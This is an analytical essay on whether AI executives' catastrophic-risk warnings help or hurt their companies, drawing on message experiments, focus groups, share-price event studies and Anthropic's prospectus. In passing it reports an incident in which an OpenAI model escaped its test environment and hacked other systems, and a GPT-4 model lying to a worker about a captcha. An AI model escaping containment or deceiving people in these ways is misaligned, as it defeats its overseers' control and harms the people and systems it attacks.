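Which of the two audiences matters more can change as a company grows. A young AI company needs money from perhaps a few dozen large investors and can survive without being popular. Later it needs towns to accept its data centers, households to pay for subscriptions and legislators not to restrict it.

Suppose that a warning raises the price of a company's new shares by 5% but costs it 1% of its yearly revenue through lost customers and stricter rules. If the company is selling $30 billion of shares and has revenue of $10 billion, it gains $1.5 billion at once and loses $100 million a year. A few years later, it has revenue of $200 billion and no longer needs to sell shares. The same warning now costs it $2 billion a year and brings in nothing. These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for any company that moves from relying on investors' money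 to relying on revenue from customers.

The harm may also come later than the benefit. Investors can respond to a warning within days, while a law takes months or years, and the company cannot take back what it said to raise money once voters have heard it. Established companies already seem to speak more carefully. Google's Sundar Pichai describes AI as an extension of familiar products, according to Axios, while Amodei emphasises worst cases. Google already had billions of users to reassure before it released a chatbot. If the split-audience view is right, Anthropic should sound more like Google as it comes to depend on ordinary customers and public shareholders.

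The table lists each view's predictions. Under both the backfire and split-audience views, the public becomes warier, so polls cannot distinguish between them. Investors' reactions are a better test.

| Audience | Sales-pitch view | Backfire view | Split-audience view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Pay more, because the AI looks more powerful | Pay less, because they expect new laws, lawsuits or a shutdown | Pay more, until public anger threatens profits |
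| Business customers | Buy sooner and give the model's power as a reason | Delay, ask for tougher terms or choose another supplier | Large customers buy, but those serving a wary public hesitate |
| The public | Try the product out of curiosity | Distrust the company and support restrictions | Distrust the company even while investors are impressed |
| Governments | Offer contracts and seek the company's advice | Restrict the company or try to control it | Military buyers are interested, while elected officials follow worried voters |

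## What experiments show about the effect of risk messages

The backfire view predicts that people who lose trust in AI companies will support restrictions on them. Consistent with this, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, based on a nationally representative US survey from 2023. But this correlation doesn't show that trust affects support for restrictions. People who dislike regulation in general may both trust companies and oppose new laws, so the same pattern could appear even if warnings had no effect.

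Researchers can measure the effect of a message by randomly assigning people to read different messages and comparing their answers. Random assignment should make the groups similar in their politics, experience of AI and suspicion of business, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference. Some researchers instead question a single group before and after a message. This design is weaker because people may change their answers to please the researcher or because the first questions started them thinking.

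Message tests also have significant limitations. Participants typically read one text, probably with more care than they would give a news story, and answer questions soon afterwards. In ordinary life, people have heard warnings about AI for years, alongside rebuttals, product launches and their own use of chatbots. Participants can also state an opinion without acting on it, and no published test of AI-risk messages appears to have recorded whether anyone then bought an AI product. Many participants are paid volunteers from Prolific, an online panel, so the results apply better to the public than to investors, corporate buyers or officials.

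### Perceived capability

The sales-pitch view assumes that a warning makes a model seem more capable. What people hear about a model before using it can have that effect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 Americans one of six models made by OpenAI or Anthropic. Participants first saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores, which described either the model they were about to use, a better one or a worse one. Before trying the model, those who had read about a better one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a worse one. The gap is 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers typically vary), which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. The gap narrowed over three tasks, such as writing a message to a possible employer, but did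 not close.

Most of the gap came from people who had read the unflattering description. They rated the model 0.54 points lower than people who had read an accurate one, while those who had read a flattering one rated it only 0.13 points higher. So a company whose models already have a reputation for power may not gain much from another impressive claim, and the claim may set customers up for disappointment. Participants' opinions of a model changed according to whether it met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. The quality of the work they produced with it did not predict the change. But Morabito and colleagues tested plain claims of ability that did not mention danger.

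*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of danger itself. Between January and May 2026, Americans were randomly given one of five packets of articles and questioned before and after reading it. The analysis covers the 815 people who passed a reading test. Four of the packets were neutral explanations of either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots. For each subject, one version used human terms, so that models "think" and "make decisions", while the other described the same facts as patterns and mechanisms. The evidence favoured little or no effect from the human terms on 12 of the 13 measures, and was inconclusive on whether they changed people's views of AI's ability to match human teachers. Critics have long suspected that such terms make AI sound more capable than it is, and much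 of the impact of the story of GPT-4 lying to a worker about a captcha comes from them.

The fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons. The 97 people who read this packet did not become noticeably more likely to think that AI will replace human work. On a combined measure covering doctors, teachers, other experts and human interaction, the data were about seven times as likely if readers' views had not changed as if they had. This is probably the most direct published evidence on whether people who learn that AI is dangerous conclude that it is useful, and it suggests that they do not.

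This evidence is far from decisive, though. The combined measure mixes what people think AI will be able to do with what they would prefer. A frightened reader might decide that AI will soon outperform doctors but also insist on seeing a human doctor, and the two changes could cancel out. The separate questions about ability gave inconclusive results, which is unsurprising with only 97 people. Those questions were also about AI in general, whereas a company wants customers to think highly of its own model.

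### Beliefs about danger

There is better evidence that warnings make people think AI is dangerous. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses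 tested.

This result does not show that readers thought AI was more powerful, despite the word "capability". The question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem, so someone who thought AI was more dangerous but no cleverer could also give a higher answer. The second experiment measured AI's perceived power, which tests the sales-pitch view much more directly, but the article gives no results for that measure. The researchers' data are public, so someone else could calculate them.

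In the same experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Some critics argue that it does, and that this serves the industry. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The difference disappeared in the third and largest experiment, where people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

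Stories about harm from AI can also raise concern. In a study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one such story, and readers of every story were more worried afterward.

Estimates of AI risk rose only modestly after a longer argument. In March 2026 Nate Soares, head of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed it with a host who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about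 six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one.

The survey had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Soares was also both the speaker and one of the two authors. The size of the change is therefore weak evidence of how the wider public would respond. The difference between newcomers and experts may be more informative. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. If the pattern holds elsewhere, warnings mostly affect people who have not heard many before, and a chief executive's new essay will change the views of few people who have read many of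 the earlier ones.

### Trust, use and regulation

The backfire view also requires that warnings make people trust AI companies less, avoid their products or support new laws. Experiments provide very little evidence on the first two. The closest substitute for a measure of trust in a company is how readers of the Doomsday packet viewed AI as a whole. Hou and colleagues found overwhelming evidence that those readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably, but "overwhelming" describes how sure the researchers can be that views changed, not how much they changed.

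The same readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. That would be awkward for a company like Anthropic, which publishes its test results as evidence that it is careful. But the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so some of the drop may have come from the second set of questions and not from the articles. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

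Most of the work on regulation comes from advocates. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to get the public involved in AI policy, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with older people and Trump voters. People may therefore respond quite differently to a warning that AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon than to a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, though both are catastrophic-risk warnings.

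The experiment compared messages with one another and had no control group that read no message, so its ranking doesn't show whether any of them, first or last, changed minds. Two of the paper's four authors work for Seismic, and the results support the foundation's advice that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. Still, the results agree with the British study that Andrew Ng described, in which claims about extinction largely failed to persuade people. If both are right, companies have less to fear politically from talking about extinction than from talking about jobs.

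*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, combines experiments on more than 1,000 political videos made for social media. The experiments measured how much each video increased support for the Democratic Party. Videos that combined AI with economic populism did better than videos on other topics. The example in the presentation claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises viewers a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing their home. The presentation shows the effects as dots on a chart without giving the figures, and names no sponsor.

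ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a Washington technology think tank, calls the job forecast false and accuses the pollsters of "optimizing disinformation". That may be a fair complaint about using such a video, but it does not undermine the finding that the videos worked, because a false claim can still win votes. It is less clear why they worked, since viewers may have liked the promise of free health care more than they feared AI. The example also does not mention catastrophe.

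The other side of the political argument has published less. Leading the Future, a political committee that technology executives and investors fund to promote lighter regulation, had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A group with that much money very likely tests its messages, but it does not appear to have published any results. If it has tested whether executives' warnings lose votes for the industry, it has had little reason to share the results with its opponents.

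### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Published experiments mostly vary the message rather than the speaker, so they reveal little about whether a chief executive's warning about AI persuades more people than a professor's. The executive might be more persuasive because the warning seems to go against the executive's own interest, or less persuasive because listeners suspect a sales pitch. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, describes a test built around several prominent people with strong opinions on AI. But prominent people with different opinions also say different things, so this test cannot easily separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message.

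Focus groups from the summer of 2026 offer tentative evidence of how people respond to risk messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies develop AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked others. Engagious reports that this had a sizable effect. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed like mere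 conjecture.

This was not a randomized experiment, and the script also changed in other ways between the rounds. For example, the August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanizing. Engagious published only a summary, which omits the number of participants and the funder. The purpose of the exercise was to find a persuasive case for regulation. Even so, the comparison suggests that an executive's warning is weaker evidence of danger than an actual incident.

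Participants in the July groups also supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so executives' warnings may not be needed to make regulation popular. Participants also did not believe many of the optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy, so companies that replaced their warnings with promises of miracles might lose credibility as well.

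Interviews can help explain why some people hear a risk warning as honest and others hear it as marketing. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and on millions of news articles and social media posts. It describes how people make sense of AI through frames, or ready-made ways of interpreting events, and can combine the same basic ideas to suit their purposes. For instance, an entrepreneur may connect powerful computer chips with a new industrial revolution, while a critic connects them with the fear of losing control. Someone who already sees AI news as salesmanship can probably interpret a warning that way as easily as a product launch. But the interviewees worked in the field, and interviews cannot show how many members of the public think this way or whether they buy less as a result.

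No published experiment appears to have measured what a company's own warning does to that company's reputation, let alone its sales.

### Crossing the speaker with the message

A suitable experiment would vary the speaker and the message separately, using two speakers and four messages for a total of eight groups. Half of the participants would read a statement from the head of an AI company, and half would read the same statement from an academic with no AI product to sell. Researchers could truthfully attribute the 22-word 2023 statement on extinction to either Altman or the university scientist Yoshua Bengio, because both signed it. For the other messages, they would need both speakers to agree to the text in advance, or else tell participants afterwards that the attributions were invented.

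| Message | Purpose |
|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | The warning whose effect the researchers want to measure |
| AI will soon be extremely capable, with no mention of danger | To find out whether danger adds anything to a simple boast |
| AI could eliminate many jobs | To separate fear of catastrophe from fear of unemployment |
| A neutral description of the company | To show what people think without any of these claims |

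All participants would then rate how capable the company's AI is and how trustworthy the company is, and say whether they support stricter regulation. They should also rate a competitor, since a warning could improve the image of the whole industry without helping the company that gave it.

The most useful result is the difference between two changes in ratings. The first is the change when the executive gives the warning instead of the neutral description, and the second is the same change for the academic. Suppose trust in the company starts at 4.0 out of 7, and falls to 3.8 after the executive's warning but to 3.5 after the academic's. The executive's warning lowers trust by 0.2 points. But if academics are going to warn the public anyway, the company may do better to speak first, because the same warning lowers trust by 0.3 points less when it comes from the company. Researchers can measure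 this difference only if they test both speakers.

Such an experiment is feasible, because it would need fewer people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. About 780 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 in all, would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-standard-deviation difference between differences.

Sales are harder to study than opinions. Researchers could offer every participant a choice between $20 in cash and a month's subscription to one of several chatbots, then check later who kept paying with their own money. If 10% of participants normally chose the company's chatbot, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 12%. They would need a separate study for corporate buyers, perhaps asking purchasing managers to choose between suppliers whose public statements differ.

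An AI company could cheaply test how a catastrophic-risk warning affects subscriptions by showing its latest one to a random half of the visitors to its sign-up page and counting how many in each half subscribe. Online businesses routinely test their web pages this way. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published results from any such test of a catastrophic-risk warning.

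## How share prices moved after two calls to slow down

Unlike people who answer a survey about AI, investors lose money if they misjudge a company. In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic twice called for AI development to slow down, and both times share prices moved sharply on the next day of trading. AI shares fell after the first call, in September. On the day of the second, in November, Anthropic's own shares rose 16%. Both messages described danger and called for slower progress, so the price moves cannot show how investors respond to a warning alone.

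### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved after news, beyond what the wider market explains. The researcher first uses several months of earlier prices to learn how closely the share follows the market. That relationship gives an expected return for the day of the news, and the abnormal return is the remainder:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

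Here β (beta) is the percentage the share typically moves when the market moves 1%, and α (alpha) is the share's average daily drift, which is usually close to zero.

A hypothetical company has a β of 1.5 and no drift. Its chief executive warns of catastrophe over a weekend, and on Monday the market falls 2% while the company's shares fall 5%. The expected return was −3%, so the abnormal return is −2%. Whether that is meaningful depends on how much the abnormal returns usually vary. If their standard deviation is 1.5%, the shares will miss their expected return by at least 2 percentage points on about 18% of ordinary days.

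Suppose the company also announced that weekend that its next product would be late, and this news alone lowered the price by 3%, so the warning must have raised it by 1%. The formula still gives −2%, because it removes the market's movement but not the effect of other news about the company. Researchers usually drop events that overlap like this, or average over many events in the hope that the effects of other news cancel out.

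The method also measures only the effect that investors hadn't already priced in. If they thought an announcement was 80% likely, the share price should move by only about a fifth of the announcement's full effect.

### The September sell-off

In the days before the first call, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to ifeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12. Sunil (2026) reports in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* that Sam Altman wrote the same day that he agreed, and that Elon Musk also backed the essay.

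The table shows how share prices moved on Monday. The closing prices for American shares and SoftBank come from Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, and the Korean figure comes from Sunil. The moves marked with an asterisk are from before the New York market closed. Sunil reports those for Micron and Intel, and Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports the rest.

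| Share or index | Move on September 14 | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | Major investor in OpenAI |
| Micron | about −7%* | Makes memory chips |
| SK Hynix | more than −6% | Makes memory chips |
| Intel | −6%* | Makes processors |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Makes the chips that train AI models |
| SpaceX | −2% | Gets part of its business from AI |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Index of large American companies |
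| Meta | about +1.4%* | Buys chips and builds data centers |
| Microsoft | +1.6%* | Buys chips and builds data centers |
| Alphabet | almost +2%* | Buys chips and builds data centers |
| Adobe | +5.3% | Sells software that AI might replace |

The wider market explains little of the fall in chip shares. More S&P 500 shares rose than fell that day. If Nvidia normally moves twice as far as the index, its expected return was about −1% and its abnormal return about −2.4%.

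The calculation is harder for SK Hynix. South Korea's main index, the Kospi, fell 3.3%, but Choe attributes that to SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, the two most influential shares in it. Subtracting the Kospi's fall from SK Hynix's would therefore remove much of the effect the study is meant to measure. The chipmakers that fell sell to the same customers, and their shares usually rise and fall together, so ten of them falling on one day is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

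Several other things happened at the same time. In an interview published on Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public. That delayed a large payout for SoftBank, which could explain much of the fall in its share price. But ifeng's *AI狂潮突遇急刹，亚洲科技股集体下杀* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that safety concerns were one of Altman's reasons for waiting, so the effects of the postponement and the warning are hard to separate even in principle.

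Oil prices were rising, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). High rates hurt companies that borrow to build data centers, and AI shares were already slipping because investors feared they were overpriced. But expensive oil and credit should have hurt most companies, so they don't easily explain why chipmakers fell while most of the S&P 500 rose.

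None of these share prices is Anthropic's, because Anthropic did not go public until November. Amazon and Alphabet had both invested in it, but their stakes were a small part of either company's value, and Amazon fell about 1.6% that morning while Alphabet rose. The sell-off therefore shows that Amodei's essay probably lowered the value of other companies, but not whether it made Anthropic more or less valuable.

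### What investors expected to change

Chipmakers such as Nvidia fell after the essay, while Adobe, Autodesk and Intuit, which had fallen sharply earlier on fears that AI competitors would undercut them, rose by between 5% and 8% on September 14. Investors apparently thought that AI might now improve more slowly. If they had read the essay as evidence that AI was becoming more powerful, as the sales-pitch view predicts, chipmakers should have gained and the software companies that AI threatens should have lost. Nor would a greater fear that AI will kill everyone explain why investors sold Nvidia and bought Adobe, since both shares would be worthless in that case.

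Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centers while AI keeps improving quickly. If progress slows, he said, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already own. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and had more cash left over. Nvidia earns less when the cloud companies spend less, which would explain why the two groups' shares moved in opposite directions. The pattern held until the close, when the part of the S&P 500 that includes Alphabet and Meta was up 2.79% and the technology sector was down 1.67%.

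Other analysts thought the market had overreacted. Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein sees a slowdown as different from a pause, and thinks demand for chips now comes more from running existing models. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and others would use the time to catch up. That could also explain why Meta's shares rose, but it implies that those companies would keep buying chips.

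Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, since no laboratory had announced that it would stop training models. But investors did not have to be convinced of a slowdown for Nvidia's shares to fall. If a real slowdown would take 30% off Nvidia's value, an abnormal return of −2.4% means only that investors raised their estimate of its probability by eight percentage points. That weekend, President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown, which may have limited the fall.

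Earlier warnings seem to have moved markets less. *5000亿美元的噪音* (格隆, 2026), a Chinese market commentary, puts the worldwide loss in chip and AI hardware shares at more than $500 billion. It says the 2023 open letter, in which Musk and thousands of others called for a six-month pause, had almost no effect. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign that letter, whereas in September 2026 two people whose companies account for much of the demand for chips said they wanted to go more slowly. Similarly, Choe dates the jump in investors' worries to the weekend of the essay and not to Coxon's resignation a few days before, although Coxon's message was more frightening. Fewer chip purchases would reduce next year's revenue, so investors can price in a hint of them more easily than a prediction of extinction.

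### The November delay

On Monday, November 30, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei published a second essay and announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was not a response to any particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to the company's value (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). The Nasdaq gained 1.45% and the S&P 500 0.65% (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound*).

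A proper event study of this day is impossible because the shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate a reliable β. But the market's gain cannot account for the rise at any plausible β. Even if Anthropic moves three times as far as the Nasdaq, its expected return was about 4.4%, which leaves an abnormal return of 11.5%.

It is much less clear that a 16% gain was unusual for Anthropic. On their second day of trading, the shares were about 10% below the previous close (Reuters, *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). On Friday, November 27, the last trading day before the announcement, they rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). Since the shares could gain 11% without any announcement about training, the 16% gain may also have had other causes.

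Amodei's announcement came out before the market opened, and prices usually adjust to simple news within minutes. Yet the shares rose about another 8% between the opening and the close. Some investors may have needed time to think about an essay of more than 4,000 words, but it is at least as likely that they were responding to something else.

### Encryption, relief or approval

Over the weekend, rumours spread in the AI industry that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some of the encryption that protects the internet. On Monday Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) treats this as the main cause of the rise. Some experts thought the rumours were overblown, but on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical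 weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public.

Other share prices support this explanation. Cloudflare, which protects websites, rose 11.9% on November 30, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10.1% and 8.3%. A threat to encryption gives investors a reason to buy shares in those companies, but there is no obvious reason to buy them because of a six-week delay in training an AI model.

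Anthropic's shares also kept climbing when encryption was in the news. They opened on December 2 at $106.65, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026), almost exactly their closing price on the day of the announcement. A day later they reached a record $123.18 as investors weighed the latest news about cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

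If the rumours did drive the price, investors were paying for a dangerous capability, which is close to what the sales-pitch view describes. But Anthropic could have benefited from the discovery without warning anyone about catastrophe. By comparison, Alphabet's shares rose 7.35% the same day after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best, a ranking unrelated to danger.

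A second possibility is that investors were relieved. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, and they may have feared one longer than six weeks. His new essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But for relief to explain the whole abnormal return, fear of a long halt would have to have been lowering the share price by more than a tenth. Reuters' account of the November fall mentions doubts about Anthropic's valuation and the returns on AI spending, but not fear of a halt.

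Investors may also have known about the delay already. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) dates that disclosure to October 26, five weeks before the essay. If this was the same delay, which is unclear, the announcement contained little news, and an efficient market should hardly have moved. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the same prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Investors who had read it that way would have been surprised on November 30.

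정 mentions a third explanation, that stronger safety measures had made the company more trusted. This is possible even if shareholders weren't worried about extinction. The delay was partly meant to make the model harder to steal, and a company whose most valuable property is a file that thieves can copy has ordinary commercial reasons to protect it. The best check would be whether Anthropic gained at the expense of less cautious competitors, but this is hard to tell from share prices because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly and Alphabet had good news of its own.

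Finally, some buyers may have thought the shares were cheap. The price had been below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them only the week before. Reuters also cites an estimate that funds that track stock indexes could buy up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year, and these funds buy regardless of what the chief executive writes.

The encryption explanation fits the evidence best because it also accounts for the security companies' share prices and the further rise on December 2 and 3. The 7% rise at the opening could still be partly due to the delay. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the times when Amodei's essay and the Reuters report appeared would help separate the two effects.

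Chip shares rose after Amodei's second call, whereas they had fallen after the one in September. He again asked for the whole industry to slow down, and this time he wanted governments to block models that became more capable without becoming safer. Micron rose 6.7% and Broadcom 3.8%, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Nvidia fell more than 2% early in the day but finished higher. Perhaps investors no longer found the message new, or had noticed since September that the cloud companies were still buying chips. Because chip shares moved in opposite directions after two similar appeals by the same speaker within eleven weeks, neither day is a good basis for a general rule.

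### Ten years of news about AI risk

Researchers usually deal with the noise in a single event by studying many events. If the standard deviation of Anthropic's abnormal returns is 5% on ordinary days and a warning moves the price by 1%, they would need about 200 warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At six prominent warnings a year, that would take more than 30 years. They would need only about eight warnings to have the same chance of detecting a 5% effect, so they may soon be able to rule out a large effect but not a small one.

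*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) avoids this problem by using news coverage from every day instead of a few dramatic ones. Shen collected the 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. A computer model sorted their vocabulary into 18 recurring topics, and Shen kept the 14 that concerned harm from AI. Shen then matched those topics with a standard list of AI risks from MIT to produce a daily measure of news about four types of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

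The next step resembles an event study, except that news takes the place of the market. For each American share, Shen estimated a β, which measures how much the price tends to move when coverage of a given risk is unexpectedly heavy. Weekend news counts towards Monday's return, as it must for Amodei's September essay. Shen then asked whether the most sensitive shares earned more over the following month than the least sensitive ones. If they did, investors were demanding a higher return for holding them, and the risk is "priced".

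Only the misinformation category passed the test. The fifth of shares most sensitive to it beat the least sensitive fifth by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year, after adjusting for the usual influences on share prices. Despite its name, the category is measured from a single topic about elections, government policy and the regulation of AI. Its peaks follow policy news such as the EU's AI Act, a White House executive order and the safety promises that technology companies made to governments. Shen interprets such news as making the rules clearer. On this view, investors want a higher return for owning companies that invest heavily, because those companies gain most from clear rules and suffer most when the rules are in doubt.

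In Shen's data, the sensitive shares did relatively well when governments acted, whereas in the backfire view investors mark a company down because they expect new laws. A warning that leads to a clear law might therefore hurt investors less than one that leads to years of argument about what the law will be.

The result is not very strong. Without the adjustments, the difference between the two groups was 0.43% a month, which could easily be due to chance. The sensitivity was also unstable, as the gap in β between the most and least sensitive groups shrank to about a twentieth of its earlier size in the month after Shen sorted the shares. The finding held in all 30 versions of a second test, but these versions reuse the same shares and news, so they are not 30 separate confirmations.

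Shen's work provides almost no evidence about extinction risk. MIT's list has a category for failures of AI safety, but Shen could not test it because none of the 14 topics matched it closely enough. The Journal had printed such stories, including one about an AI pioneer who feared human extinction, but they were apparently too few, or too mixed up with other subjects, to form their own topic. The nearest category Shen tested was malicious use, which covers autonomous weapons, surveillance and people tricking chatbots into misbehaving. Shen found no reliable sign that investors demanded a higher return for that risk.

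## Extinction risk in Anthropic's share prospectus

A prospectus is the document in which a company describes its business to investors before selling them shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces it back to the railway manias. Anthropic first published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. It listed human extinction among the dangers, and investors later paid more for the shares than the company had planned to ask. Because companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, this is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that such warnings are a sales pitch.

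### Why the lists are so long

American law lets buyers of newly issued shares sue the company if its prospectus misstates an important fact or leaves out one that belonged there. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's shares had fallen from $83 to $50 because of a danger that the prospectus left out, buyers could have claimed up to $33 a share, or about $37 billion on all the shares in the offering. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, does not vouch for what companies write. A notice to that effect appears on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus.

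A company risks little by comparison when it lists a danger that never comes true. The SEC asks companies to keep their risk factors concise, but investors cannot win damages over a list that is too long. Courts are also more forgiving of an optimistic forecast that comes with specific warnings. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

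An essay by a chief executive carries much less legal risk than a prospectus. Investors who sue over an essay must usually show that the executive made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and they can rarely sue over an omission. So Dario Amodei chooses to write about catastrophe in his essays, but Anthropic may discuss it in a prospectus only to protect itself legally. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expected talk of extinction to attract investors.

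### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words over more than 90 pages, nearly a third of the filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Meta's ran to 15,600 words when it went public as Facebook in 2012. SpaceX's filled 38 pages when it went public in June 2026, Ortutay reported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosures unusually exhaustive.

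The length of a company's risk list is a poor measure of danger, though. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has the second-longest list in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, but few people fear that quantum computers will cause deaths. Much of Anthropic's list also covers ordinary business risks, such as the cost of computing power and dependence on a few large customers.

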